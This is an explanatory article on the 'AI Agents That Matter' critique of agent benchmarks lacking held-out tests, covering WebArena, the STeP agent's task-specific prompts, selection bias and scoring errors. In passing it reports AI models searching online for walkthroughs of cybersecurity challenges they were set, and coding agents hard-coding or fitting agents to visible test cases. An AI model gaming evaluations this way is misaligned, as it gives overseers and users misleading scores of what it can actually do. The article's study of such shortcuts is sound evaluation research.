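# The "AI Agents That Matter" critique: missing held-out tests and inflated agent benchmark scores

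## Agent benchmarks, held-out tests and the 2024 Princeton paper

An AI agent, as researchers now usually use the term, is a system in which a language model takes a series of actions, such as clicking links or running code, to complete a task. Developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether an agent has succeeded. An agent's score is the share of tasks it completes, and public leaderboards rank agents by score. In July 2024, five Princeton University researchers argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) that many agent benchmarks lack an adequate held-out test set, meaning tasks that developers do not use while building an agent and that serve only to score it. Without one, a high score may show only that the agent fits the tasks its developers already knew.

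In AI, the word "agent" has long covered anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Kapoor and colleagues note that this definition includes a thermostat, and they prefer to treat being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic when it works in a more complicated environment, when it has less human supervision, or when the language model, instead of a fixed program, determines what happens next. For testing, the more useful distinction is between the model and everything around it. The surrounding prompts, tools and control code form the scaffold (some engineers say "harness"), which turns the model's text into clicks and commands and passes the results back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of an agent therefore tests the scaffold and the model together.

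### How a run becomes a score

WebArena is a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. In *WebArena* (2023), Zhou, Xu and colleagues built working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a Reddit-style discussion forum, a GitLab site where programmers share code, and the administration pages of a web store. They added a map, an offline Wikipedia and some small tools, and filled the sites with real data, including about 90,000 products and 127,390 forum posts. Everything runs on the tester's own computers because live sites change from week to week and often block automated visitors, so two agents run on them a month apart would not face the same test.

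The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, which are requests with blanks that the authors filled in 3.3 ways on average. One template is a request to create an account identical to the user's account on another site, and each variant names a different pair of sites.

At the start of a run the agent receives a task in ordinary English, together with the address and contents of the current page. It replies with one action, perhaps a click on a numbered button. The site responds, the agent receives the new page, and the cycle repeats until the agent stops or, in the authors' own experiments, reaches a limit of 30 steps. A program then examines the result and awards 1 or 0. If r_i is the mark on task i, the benchmark score is

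score = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_812) / 812,

so each task is worth about an eighth of a percentage point.

The program checks results differently depending on the task. Some tasks require an answer in words. In one, the agent must name the customer with the most cancellations, and its answer has to match "Samantha Jones" exactly. Where many wordings would be right, a second language model compares the answer with a reference. Other tasks require the agent to change something on a site. In one, the agent must post to ask "whether I need a car in NYC". The program finds the most recent post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc", the New York forum, and that its text contains "a car in NYC". The route the agent took doesn't affect the result, which is sensible because a website usually offers several.

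Zhou and colleagues' best agent on WebArena, GPT-4 with a general-purpose prompt, scored 14.41 percent, or 117 tasks. Five computer science students scored 78.24 percent on a sample of 170 tasks. A side experiment in the same paper showed that an agent's score depends on its prompt as well as its model. The original prompt told agents to give up on any task they believed impossible, as some WebArena tasks are. With that instruction, GPT-4 scored 11.70 percent, largely because it wrongly declared more than half of the feasible tasks impossible. Deleting that one sentence from the prompt gained 22 tasks with the same model.

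Scoring can also be wrong. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a human review of a 165-task version of the benchmark, points out that exact string matching or output formatting can change an agent's score with no change in what the agent achieved. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks and repaired the checks, which cut false negatives (correct runs marked as failures) by about 11 percent for the baseline agent tested. These errors are separate from the Princeton complaint, which would apply even if every check were perfect, because an agent that has the answers in advance would still get full marks.

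### Development data and test data

Machine learning has long had a rule against grading a system on the examples its developers used to build it, partly because picking the best of several versions inflates the score. Suppose a developer writes twenty versions of an agent, each of which would complete 30 percent of tasks in the long run, and runs them all on the same 200 tasks. Chance gives the scores a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. If the versions succeed and fail independently, the best of the twenty will score about 36 percent on average. The developer keeps that version and reports 36 percent, but on 200 new tasks it would score about 30. The effect is smaller for real versions of one agent, which tend to pass and fail the same tasks. It can still occur without cheating or special knowledge of the tasks, because the developer picks the best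 version on the same tasks that supply the published score.

The gap grows when developers also read through the failures and adjust the agent to fix them. This is called overfitting, where a system fits the tasks used to develop it and does worse on new ones. The usual precaution is to divide the data, as Kapoor and colleagues did in their own experiment on HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They took 100 questions from the training portion. In their most elaborate design, they drew worked examples for the agent's prompt from 50 of these and used the other 50 to choose among candidate agents. They then scored the chosen agent on 200 questions from a separate evaluation portion. Those 200 had played no part in the choice, so luck in choosing could not raise the final score.

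A shortcut is any way to score on a benchmark without having the ability it is meant to measure, and overfitting is one kind. In WebArena's car question, for example, an agent could pass by posting only the words "a car in NYC" to the right forum, without asking anything. Agents also find shortcuts on their own. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lists cases from its test logs in which models searched online for walkthroughs of the cybersecurity challenges they were given.

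Contamination is the presence of test tasks or answers in a model's training data. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) compare two students who both score 92 percent on an exam, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key. The score alone does not distinguish them, and outsiders usually cannot inspect what a commercial model saw in training. Angulo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions brought a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, up to the level of GPT-4. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that examples meant to be held out may still end up in training sets, which take in more and more of the internet.

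Even a clean test can mislead if it differs from the conditions an agent meets later. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build a system and those it later encounters, and it tends to lower performance. Drift is distribution shift over time. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of an agent that can book flights today but breaks when the booking site changes its layout. WebArena's sites don't change, which helps in comparing agents but doesn't show how they will perform as the web changes. How much shift a test should include depends on the benchmark's level of generality, meaning the range of tasks its score is intended to cover. A benchmark for using the web in general should include more shift than one for booking flights on a single site.

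### The lookup table

All of this applies to language models on their own, but Kapoor and colleagues think agents are in a worse position, partly because agent benchmarks are small, typically a few hundred tasks. Because agent runs are slow and expensive, there is pressure to make the benchmarks even smaller. *WebArena Verified*, for example, comes with a 137-task subset that cuts the cost of evaluation by 83 percent. The fewer the tasks, the easier it is to prepare for each. More important, developers can write knowledge of the test tasks into the scaffold, where it is present on every run, whereas a model may not recall a test question it saw in training.

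The paper's most extreme example is a lookup table, which in principle could score 100 percent on many agent benchmarks. For WebArena, the table would have 812 rows, one for each task. The row for the task about cancellations would contain "Samantha Jones", and the row for the car question would contain a recorded series of clicks and keystrokes that ends in a suitable post. The "agent" would find the row for its task and play back the contents, without using a language model. This would work because Zhou and colleagues published the tasks, and because their sites return to the same starting state after a reset, so the same actions lead to the same pages. These properties also make the benchmark reproducible. The "Samantha Jones" row may be wrong if the shop's order histories change, and the table would have no row for a new task.

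Anyone reading the code would probably notice such a table, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. They worry more about subtler cases between the table and a fully general agent. One such case could arise in WebArena, where a prompt explaining how to handle a single template would help with three or four test tasks on average, and 241 such prompts would cover the whole benchmark. These prompts would not guarantee success, because variants of a template differ in difficulty. For example, copying one code repository is easy, but copying every repository that belongs to Facebook takes many repeated steps. GPT-4 completed every variant for only four of the 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues examined.

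*Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a later web agent, describes a milder case, in which the developers added category-specific prompts for WebArena that they call lightweight. Such prompts may contain only what a new employee would learn about the company's software in a morning, or they may contain the solution to a recurring kind of task. Readers cannot tell which from the score. STeP, the agent in the Princeton paper's case study, went further by including written instructions for particular kinds of WebArena tasks.

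The claim in "AI Agents That Matter" that overfitting is "a much more serious problem" than contamination is less certain. It is based on how agents work, not on a measurement of the two effects, and the 13-billion-parameter result shows that contamination can also have a large effect. A scaffold consists of prompts and code, which people can read if the developers publish them, whereas nobody can simply read a test question off a model's weights. Hardcoded knowledge therefore affects scores more reliably than contamination does but is easier to find, at least for someone willing to go through each agent's code.

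### The paper and its versions

Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl, Zachary Siegel, Nitya Nadgir and Arvind Narayanan wrote the paper, with Kapoor and Stroebl as joint first authors. They posted the preprint on 1 July 2024, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a peer-reviewed version in May 2025. The argument about shortcuts and the STeP case study are nearly word for word the same in both. The main difference in this part is the number of benchmarks surveyed, which rose from 17 in the preprint to 33 in the journal version.

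In *New paper*, the blog post announcing the preprint, the authors compared agent research to the early days of machine learning, before the common task method took hold. Under that method, competitors build systems on shared data and a referee scores them on data they have not seen. The authors thought loose evaluation was feeding hype about agents, but they were cautiously optimistic that practice would change quickly, partly because researchers in the field tend to share code and data, which makes errors easier to spot.

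The paper also argues that evaluations should control for cost, that developers choosing an agent for a product need different benchmarks from people researching models, and that many published agent results are hard to reproduce. The held-out-test argument is independent of these. The lookup table, for example, costs almost nothing to run and anyone could reproduce its score, but it would fail on held-out tasks.

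## The case that missing held-out tests inflate agent scores

"AI Agents That Matter" argues that a benchmark score is useful if it estimates how accurate an agent will be in the real world. Shortcuts make the score a poor estimate, and Kapoor and colleagues stress that developers may take them unintentionally. The paper's remedy is to test agents on held-out tasks. Its core principle is that the more general an agent should be, the more the held-out set should differ from the training set.

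"Training set" here must include any task the developers ran or read while they worked, because building an agent out of prompts and code may involve no training.

### Four levels of generality

The narrowest benchmarks, which Kapoor and colleagues call distribution-specific, cover one task and ignore distribution shift. The paper's example is US grade-school mathematics problems, for which a random sample of further problems from the same distribution is enough for a held-out test.

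Their survey of benchmarks puts Jericho at this level. Jericho is a collection of text-adventure games, such as *Zork*, in which the agent reads a description of a room and types commands. In *Interactive Fiction Games* (2019), Hausknecht and colleagues trained separate copies of their learning agents on each game and scored each copy on the game it had trained on. The better of their two designs, which received a list of valid commands at every step, earned an average of 10.7 percent of the available points. An agent written to play unfamiliar games, with one attempt and no such help, earned 4.9 percent. They acknowledged that training and testing on the same game did not demonstrate general game playing, and they proposed that future work train and test agents on different games.

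A task-specific benchmark also covers a single task, such as buying a product online, but its score should still apply when conditions change. Designers therefore need out-of-distribution samples, which differ from the cases developers worked with. *WebShop* (2022) describes a simulated shop with 12,087 shopping instructions. Its test set is a random 500 of these, so it contains only in-distribution samples. The survey credits WebShop for also running the agents on the real Amazon and eBay sites without retraining them. The agent with the highest success rate in the simulated shop, 29.1 percent, completed 27 percent of 100 instructions on Amazon and 21 percent on eBay. This agent had probably learned little that worked only in the simulation. Its eBay score was lower, but people also did worse there (40 percent, against 65 percent on Amazon), and a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of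 8 or 9 points.

Domain-general benchmarks concern any task within a field such as web browsing, and for these the designers should hold out whole tasks. *Mind2Web* (2023) is the survey's main example of a benchmark that does. It contains 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, with saved pages on which an agent must predict each step that a person took. Its designers trained models on 1,009 tasks and kept three test sets:

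- 252 tasks on websites that also appear in training
- 177 tasks on new websites from familiar categories
- 912 tasks from two whole categories, Information and Service, that training left out

(The designers call these categories "domains". In the Princeton paper's vocabulary the whole web is one domain, so the survey counts them as held-out tasks.)

The best trained model got 52.0 percent of steps right on familiar websites, 38.9 percent on new websites and 39.6 percent on websites in new categories. If the three sets are equally hard, testing only on familiar websites would have overstated the model's performance elsewhere by 12 or 13 points. There is fairly good evidence that they are. GPT-3.5, which had seen only three worked examples, scored 17.4, 16.2 and 18.6 percent, and *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports similar results on all three sets for a web agent not trained on Mind2Web. GPT-4's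 score did fall, from 36.2 percent to 30.1 and 26.4, though on only 50 tasks per set. So most of the gap probably comes from training on the websites, and some may come from difficulty. The trained model did about as well on new categories as on new websites, which suggests that it had learned more about how particular sites work than about what people do on them.

Even the 52.0 percent may be too high. *AdaptAgent* (2024) compared the wording of Mind2Web's tasks and found highly similar pairs split between the training set and the familiar-website test set, which a random division does nothing to prevent.

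WebArena has no held-out tasks. Zhou and colleagues call all 812 of its tasks "test examples", but these are public and the survey found no other set, so a developer who wants to know where an agent fails will naturally look at the same tasks that are used to score it. The survey suggests adding new websites and new kinds of task, such as booking a train.

Fully general benchmarks, the top level, compare agents across several domains, for example by testing one agent on both web browsing and robotics. Their designers should hold out entire domains. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, wrote 466 questions for general assistants that require web browsing, reasoning and the use of various tools. They published the questions but withheld the answers to 300 of them for a leaderboard. The survey could not establish that those 300 differ in kind from the rest, so it classed them as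 in-distribution samples, three levels short of the requirement. Kapoor and colleagues are unsure that anyone needs fully general benchmarks, since combining several domain-general ones might work better.

### What the survey counted

Kapoor and colleagues took agent benchmarks from three existing collections and a 2024 workshop, and added others they already knew. They assigned each benchmark a level and checked whether its holdout suited that level. The table shows how many passed.

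| Level | What designers should hold out | 2024 preprint | 2025 journal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | In-distribution samples | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Task-specific | Out-of-distribution samples | 3 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| Domain-general | Tasks | 1 of 8 | 3 of 18 |
| Fully general | Domains | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| All | | 5 of 17 | 8 of 33 |

Seven benchmarks in the preprint and 17 in the journal version had no holdout and, according to the main text, no indication that one was planned. The problem became slightly more common as the sample grew, since 10 of the 16 benchmarks added for the journal version had no holdout.

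The pass rates depend heavily on judgement. Many benchmark papers do not state how general their scores should be, so Kapoor and colleagues made what they call their "best guess", which can decide whether a benchmark passes. ScienceWorld, a set of elementary science exercises, and ALFWorld, a set of household chores, both test agents on familiar kinds of task in altered surroundings. ScienceWorld passes because it is classed as task-specific, while ALFWorld fails because it is classed as domain-general, which would require new kinds of chore.

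The survey accepts a stated intention to create a holdout in place of an actual one, so Jericho passes because of a proposal under "Future Work". The survey is stricter with MINT, a benchmark for using tools, and τ-bench, which tests agents that deal with customers. The appendix notes that the designers of both planned to add new tasks, yet both count among the benchmarks with no holdout or plan for one, of which there are seven in the preprint and 17 in the journal version. This classification is defensible because new tasks are not automatically a held-out set, but only five benchmarks in the preprint and 15 in the journal version had neither a holdout nor planned additions.

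The journal version also has small discrepancies. Its detailed list contains 9 task-specific and 19 domain-general benchmarks, but its summary gives 10 and 18. The list also describes a suitable holdout for both distribution-specific benchmarks, although the summary credits only one. None of this changes the overall result much. The survey does not seem to favour its authors' own work. CORE-Bench, whose first author, Siegel, also co-wrote the survey, fails because its test papers come from the same scientific disciplines as its training papers.

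Around half of the benchmarks had no separate test tasks, and this is the most solid finding because it needs no guess about levels. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) used different criteria and also found widespread flaws. Seven of the ten benchmarks it assessed had problems with task validity, meaning that an agent could succeed at a task without the ability being tested, or have the ability and fail. But neither count measures how much scores are inflated. Without a holdout, nobody can check a score for overfitting, but an agent may still carry over to new conditions reasonably well, as the WebShop agent did.

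### Two illustrations of the size of the error

*Illustration 1: the margin of error.* Take an agent that scores 35.8 percent on 812 tasks, as STeP did on WebArena. If the tasks are independent, the standard error is

√(0.358 × 0.642 / 812) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points. The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times as large, about 3.3 points, which gives a range of roughly 32.5 to 39.1 percent. WebArena's tasks are not quite independent, because they come from 241 templates. If an agent always passed or failed every variant of a template together, the margin would be closer to 6 points.

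Either margin applies only to tasks like the 812, because it accounts only for chance in which tasks the designers wrote for these sites in this style. Suppose the same agent would complete only 15 percent of tasks on websites its developers had never seen. Testing it on ten times as many tasks from the original sites would shrink the margin to about 1 point, but the range would still centre on 35.8 percent. The estimate would be more precise but no more relevant to other websites.

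*Illustration 2: selection.* In the earlier example, picking the best of twenty versions of an agent added about 6 points to its score. Suppose a developer instead tries 50 variants on 200 tasks. Each variant would complete 35 percent of such tasks in the long run, and their errors are independent. The standard deviation of each score is

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 200) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The best variant will therefore score about 42.6 percent, which is 7 to 8 points too high.

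The excess depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the variants' scores had a correlation of 0.75, the excess would fall by half, to just under 4 points. It would also be just under 4 points with independent errors on a larger benchmark of 812 tasks.

The two errors need different remedies. A fresh random sample of similar tasks removes the selection error, but it would not reveal that an agent relies on knowledge of particular websites, since that knowledge would help just as much with new requests on the same sites. Benchmark designers have to change the websites or the tasks to detect that reliance. "AI Agents That Matter" therefore asks for held-out tasks that differ more from the development tasks as the claim about the agent gets broader.

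### Responsibility and secrecy

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark designers should be responsible for preventing shortcuts, because a designer can close off a shortcut for every agent on the leaderboard at once. Otherwise, somebody has to inspect the prompts and code of each agent, including every new entry. They also credit benchmarks that put all competitors on equal terms with much of the progress in machine learning over the past half century.

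This seems right as far as prevention goes, though it demands a lot of designers. They can't anticipate every way conditions might change, but "AI Agents That Matter" asks only that they identify the most likely changes for the task. Where possible, they can also test leading agents on the corresponding real-world task, as WebShop's designers did. Agent developers should still disclose what they wrote into their prompts, which takes little effort.

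The paper also advises designers to consider keeping the test set secret, to prevent both contamination and overfitting. It gives this advice more firmly for tests of drift, because if a benchmark published altered versions of its websites, developers could prepare for those particular alterations.

Some benchmarks protect their test sets better than others. OSU NLP Group, which maintains Mind2Web, leaves the test set out of the open download to limit leakage, but tells researchers how to obtain it. This makes models less likely to be trained on the tasks by accident, but does little to stop a developer who wants to study them. GAIA offers stronger protection because developers cannot look up the answers to its 300 leaderboard questions. They can still read the questions, though, and Mialon and colleagues found that people answer 92 percent of GAIA correctly. A determined team could work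 out most of the answers by hand and store them in a lookup table.

Withholding answers also makes a benchmark less convenient to use. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a later project with the same two lead authors as *AI Agents That Matter*, ran GAIA on its 165 public validation questions instead of the withheld set. If the tasks are secret too, outsiders cannot audit them. Researchers were able to find and repair faulty checks in WebArena because its tasks were public.

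Repeated submissions can also inflate scores on a hidden test. If the developer in Illustration 2 submitted all 50 variants to a hidden set of 200 tasks and published the best result, the 7 or 8 points would return, even if nobody had read any of the tasks. A hidden test therefore also needs a limit on submissions. Most of the evidence on how much secrecy changes scores in practice dates from 2025 and 2026.

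### Agents built for one job

One objection is that many useful agents are narrow on purpose. A company that wants an agent to handle orders in its own web store doesn't need it to book flights. Kapoor and colleagues accept this. They say that if an agent scores well on a Python benchmark but cannot program in any other language, whether this is a problem depends on the agent's purpose and on how much generality the benchmark's designers intended.

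So the required holdout depends on the claim. If the company claims that its agent can handle next week's orders, it should test the agent on orders the developers have not seen, and these can come from the same distribution. If it claims that the agent will still work after next year's redesign of the store, it should test on altered pages. If it wants to sell the agent to shops with different software, it should test on that software. In all three cases, the company cannot rely on a score from the orders it used to write the prompts. An agent with a narrow job doesn't need the broader tests, but the company still has to test it on new cases of that job.

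*Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) makes the same distinction in another field, machine fault prediction. It uses AI agents to build a separate model for each machine, and argues that building a model for a single machine is not overfitting as long as nobody tunes the model to the data used to evaluate it.

It is harder to decide whose claim about generality should determine what a benchmark holds out. A benchmark's designers may want to encourage general web agents, while one developer enters an agent built for a few known sites and a downstream developer reads the leaderboard as a guide to the whole web. Kapoor and colleagues treat WebArena as domain-general because Zhou and colleagues criticised earlier test environments for lacking task diversity, but they admit that they could not confirm that this was the intention. The uncertainty makes little difference because WebArena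 held out nothing that any of the readings requires: new websites and tasks if it is domain-general, altered versions of the existing sites if it is task-specific, or new requests on the existing sites under the narrowest reading.

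## The STeP agent on WebArena: the charge and the defence

When Kapoor and colleagues wrote their paper, STeP led the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8 percent, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. STeP (its developers write it SteP) stands for Stacked LLM Policies for Web Actions, and the code is public as ASAPP Research's *SteP* (2023). A web agent needs instructions for many different jobs, and a single prompt that covers them all becomes so long that the model attends less to each part and mixes up unrelated jobs. The developers' project page, *SteP*, describes their solution as a set of separate policies that the agent combines as a task requires.

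### How the stack works

A policy in STeP is a written prompt for one kind of subtask, such as finding an order or a forum. It contains instructions and worked examples. The developers wrote 14 policies for WebArena and kept each one under 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

The agent keeps its active policies in a stack, and only the top one is in use. At each step the language model receives the top policy's prompt along with the goal, the current page and its address, and a list of earlier actions. It replies with a reason and a single action, which can do one of the following:

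- act on the page, for example by clicking a button
- call another policy, which then goes on top of the stack
- stop, which removes the top policy and returns control, with an answer if there is one, to the policy below

One WebArena task is to find a forum about Pittsburgh and post the question "places for new drivers to learn driving" there. With STeP's prompts, the run should go like this:

1. A general policy at the bottom of the stack reads the request and calls `find_subreddit` with the query "Pittsburgh".
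2. `find_subreddit` goes on top. Following its instructions, the model opens the Forums page and then the alphabetical list, because the first page shows only some of the forums.
3. The model clicks the closest match and confirms that the new address contains "/f/" and the forum's name.
4. `find_subreddit` stops, and the general policy takes over again. The model fills in the submission form and posts the question.
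5. The general policy stops, which ends the run.

While the model is looking for the forum, its prompt contains no detailed instructions for the map or the shop. This also reduces token use, with successful WebArena runs averaging about 22,700 tokens, compared with 52,000 for a version with one long prompt.

### Instructions written for WebArena

Kapoor and colleagues say STeP scored high because it "hardcodes policies to solve the specific tasks included in WebArena". Their example is `find_user`, the policy for reaching a forum member's profile. STeP's developers printed all 14 policies in an appendix, which confirms the example. The instructions for `find_user` are to add "/user/" and the person's name to the site's base address. `list_products` also relies on addresses, with endings such as "?product_list_order=price" to sort the shop's products.

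Some of the other instructions are much narrower:

- `find_directions` includes a rule for the Social Security Administration in Pittsburgh, which the model should enter as "Social Security Administration, Pittsburgh".
- `search_nearest_place` has a special procedure for requests that mention CMU (Carnegie Mellon University), because the map's search does not recognise the abbreviation.
- `find_customer_review` recommends searching for only the first word of a product's name, "like Zoe, or Antonia or Chloe".
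- `search_order` supplies fixed replies. If the user spent nothing on a given date, the answer is "$0". If the user wants to change the delivery address on an order, the answer is "N/A", for not applicable.

The delivery-address rule comes closest to an answer key. Some WebArena tasks are impossible, and this rule settles one kind of request before the model looks at the site. The "/user/" rule, by contrast, would help with any new request that involves a forum member's profile. New requests on the same sites would therefore expose the Social Security rule but not the "/user/" rule.

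Other researchers see STeP the same way. *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), a paper on an agent that writes its own reusable instructions, describes STeP's policies as 14 expert-written workflows "tailored to solving WebArena". The paper's results table lists STeP separately from agents that work without expert-written workflows.

### What happens when a site changes

Kapoor and colleagues object to these policies mainly because they are brittle. If the forum moved its profiles from "/user/" to "/profile/", `find_user` would send the model to a page that no longer exists. The risk may be small for any single policy, but the researchers point out that an agent might call policies dozens of times in one task, so the overall chance of failure grows quickly.

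*Illustration 3: compounding.* Suppose a task needs 24 policy calls, each of which works 98 percent of the time. If failures are independent and the agent cannot recover from one, the chance that every call works is

0.98^24 ≈ 0.62,

or 62 percent. The agent would fail almost four tasks in ten. At 99 percent reliability per call it would complete 79 percent of tasks, and at 95 percent only 29 percent.

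These figures are hypothetical. STeP's actual runs averaged about 10 actions per WebArena task, so 24 policy calls would be unusual. If each of five calls succeeded 98 percent of the time, the agent would still complete 90 percent of its tasks.

The independence assumption is also a poor fit for drift. Once the address has changed, `find_user` fails every time, so a task that calls it ten times is at no more risk than a task that calls it once. The risk from drift depends on how many separate features of a site the task relies on. Compounding better describes ordinary slips, such as misreading a page. Still, one new address format could break every task that needs a member's profile, and this failure could not show up on WebArena because its sites never change.

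### The case for STeP

STeP's policies are prompts, so they are much more flexible than the fixed program that "hardcodes" suggests. The model still has to read each page, choose a forum when the request is vague, and decide when a subtask is finished. If `find_user` led to an error page, the model might go back and look for a link, even though its instructions include no other route.

The developers also published the policies, the code and the logs of their runs. The first limitation they list in their paper is that someone who knows the domain has to write the policies by hand for each new domain, and they suggest that future agents learn policies automatically. Kapoor and colleagues could examine STeP so closely partly because of this openness.

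The policies are also fairly reusable. The developers sort WebArena's tasks into 170 types and report that the 14 policies cover at least 50 of these types. `search_order` alone serves six types, or 30 tasks. That is much better than writing a prompt for every type, but the developers knew these tasks when they wrote the policies. The types that no policy covers, up to 120 of them, would make a rough substitute for a held-out test, and anyone could score them separately from the published logs.

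MiniWoB++, a collection of small web exercises such as ticking boxes and choosing dates, provides better evidence that the method carries over to other tasks. The developers wrote seven policies, took demonstrations from six tasks, and tested the agent on 45. STeP succeeded 96 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a single prompt with examples. On one exercise with no demonstration, finding a word in a text, the success rate rose from 26 to 98 percent. STeP had 21 example steps and the single prompt had seven, but STeP also did better when both had the same number. However, the developers chose the seven policies by looking for subtasks that recur in MiniWoB++. The experiment therefore shows that demonstrations can help with related tasks, which are easier to handle than tasks the developers had never seen.

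Appendix D of the paper has the closest thing to a test on unfamiliar websites. The developers recorded people searching for flights on the live sites of JetBlue, American Airlines and United. They gave STeP a demonstration from JetBlue only, ran it ten times on each site, and compared its actions with a person's. STeP also managed to search on the other two sites, but the single-prompt version did not generalize from its demonstration.

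This counts against any claim that STeP's design works only on sites its developers prepared for, but the test is small. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of about 74 percent, since 0.74^10 ≈ 0.05. All three sites also offer the same service through similar forms, and the test did not involve the WebArena policies, which are the ones in dispute.

Kapoor and colleagues object that the leaderboard score misleads downstream developers, who may take it as a guide to how well an agent would work in their own product. They do not accuse anyone of cheating. They describe STeP's goal as building reusable policies for a fixed set of known tasks, and write that "from this perspective, STeP's design choices make sense". They also thank two of STeP's developers, Paloma Sodhi and Yoav Artzi, for comments on a draft.

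Leaderboard positions affect how people describe agents. *WAREX* (October 2025), a study of web agents' reliability, still introduced STeP as a state-of-the-art agent on the public leaderboard and used it as one of its three test agents.

### Where the gain came from

Earlier GPT-4 agents with a single general prompt scored 14.9 percent on WebArena. When STeP's developers put their own instructions and examples into one prompt, the agent scored 20 percent with a 4,000-token limit and 23 percent with an 8,000-token limit. It scored 33.5 percent with the 14 separate policies.

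The comparison does not show that the instructions produced the first 8 points and the stack the other 10 or so. STeP used a newer version of GPT-4 than the earlier agents, which may explain part of the first gain. Its 14 policies can hold far more text than one 8,000-token prompt, so the stack may have added knowledge of the sites as well as better organisation. Both the long prompts and the stack contained instructions written for WebArena. To separate the effect of those instructions from that of the stack, the developers would have needed to run the stack without the site addresses, place names and fixed replies.

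The results for each site offer a clue. In the table, the earlier agent's scores come from *Agent Workflow Memory*, and STeP's come from ASAPP Research's published results.

| Site | Tasks | Earlier GPT-4 agent | STeP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 106 | 6% | 59.4% |
| Shop | 187 | 14% | 36.9% |
| GitLab | 180 | 15% | 31.7% |
| Map | 109 | 16% | 30.3% |
| Store administration | 182 | 11% | 24.2% |
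| Several sites | 48 | not listed | 12.5% |
| All | 812 | 14.9% | 33.5% |

The forum and the shop have 36 percent of the tasks but account for about two-thirds of the improvement. The developers say their policies cover the largest share of task types on these two sites. One would expect this pattern if the prepared instructions were responsible for much of the gain, but also if the stack simply suited those sites better.

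Kapoor and colleagues predict that the accuracy of agents like STeP would be "drastically lower" on completely new websites, because none of the hardcoded policies would work. A large fall is likely, but they did not measure it. Without usable policies, STeP would be roughly a GPT-4 agent with a general prompt, and such agents scored about 15 percent on WebArena. A fall from 33.5 to 15 percent would be drastic, and misleading instructions could lower the score further. But "none" is probably too strong, because advice to add up prices step by step would help on any shopping site, and the GitLab policies should work on other GitLab sites with the same layout.

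An agent can also reach a similar score without hand-written policies. Agent Workflow Memory scored 35.5 percent on WebArena, according to one public listing of results. But WebArena has only test tasks, so that agent had to build its workflows while working through the test, and its score does not show how it would do on new sites either.

### Errors in the scoring

Kapoor and colleagues also found faults in how STeP's developers ran and scored the benchmark. These faults are unrelated to hardcoding, and a held-out test would not fix them.

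The developers left out eight of the 812 tasks, for reasons that Kapoor and colleagues could not establish. The omission made little difference to STeP's score, which was 35.8 percent (288 of 804 tasks) and would have been 35.5 percent if it had failed all eight missing tasks.

The original logs also record some failures as successes. In the Pittsburgh task, for example, STeP found the forum and filled in the form, but the site refused the post with the message "You cannot post more. Wait a while before trying again." The model correctly concluded that it could not finish and stopped, but the log records a full score.

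The refusal came from a limit of three posts an hour on WebArena's forum, which affected 30 of the 129 forum tasks in STeP's evaluation. The limit lowers an agent's score by blocking posts that would otherwise succeed, and inflates it only when a blocked post is logged as a success. Kapoor and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but if it happened in all 30 cases, it added 3.7 points. They hold benchmark designers mainly responsible for such problems, because WebArena had no standard evaluation procedure that suited every agent.

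ASAPP Research later reran STeP on all 812 tasks, with updated WebArena code and a newer GPT-4 model, and published the logs. Its instructions now recommend waiting 21 minutes before each forum task, or about 37 hours in total for the 106 tasks that use only the forum. The 33.5 percent comes from this rerun, while the project page still gives the older 35.8 percent. The difference is about 16 tasks, but we can't tell from it how much the scoring errors had added to the older score, because the model and the benchmark code also changed.

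## Whether hidden tests would fix the problem: evidence from 2025 and 2026

Kapoor and colleagues predicted that STeP would do much worse on unfamiliar websites, but they did not test this. In 2026, two other research groups measured drops of this kind by scoring finished work on both visible and hidden cases.

### Scores on unseen tasks

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build an agent for a stated purpose, as STeP's developers did by hand. The coding agent, or builder, receives a written requirement and some visible cases. Within a fixed budget, it can submit versions of its agent and see how they score on those cases. The researchers then freeze the finished agent and run it on hidden cases.

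Ten of the 25 tasks ask for a complete new agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. Each of these tasks has two visible cases and six hidden ones. Five builders attempted all ten tasks, and in 11 of the 50 runs the final agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases. Those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50, so agents with high visible scores did no better than the rest.

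This overstates the effect of overfitting, because the hidden cases are designed to test parts of the requirement that the visible ones leave out. Agents also failed a basic validity check in 58 percent of the hidden runs that Wang and colleagues traced, nearly always by crashing or running out of time. Fragile code can crash on a new case without containing any shortcut, though one of the 11 agents did have its two visible cases hard-coded.

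Five other tasks give a cleaner comparison. In each, the builder improves an existing agent on an established benchmark, and the visible and hidden cases come from the same pool. The versions with the best visible scores gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. Part of the difference comes from the selection error in Illustration 2, but the researchers also found that builders had fitted the agent to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs.

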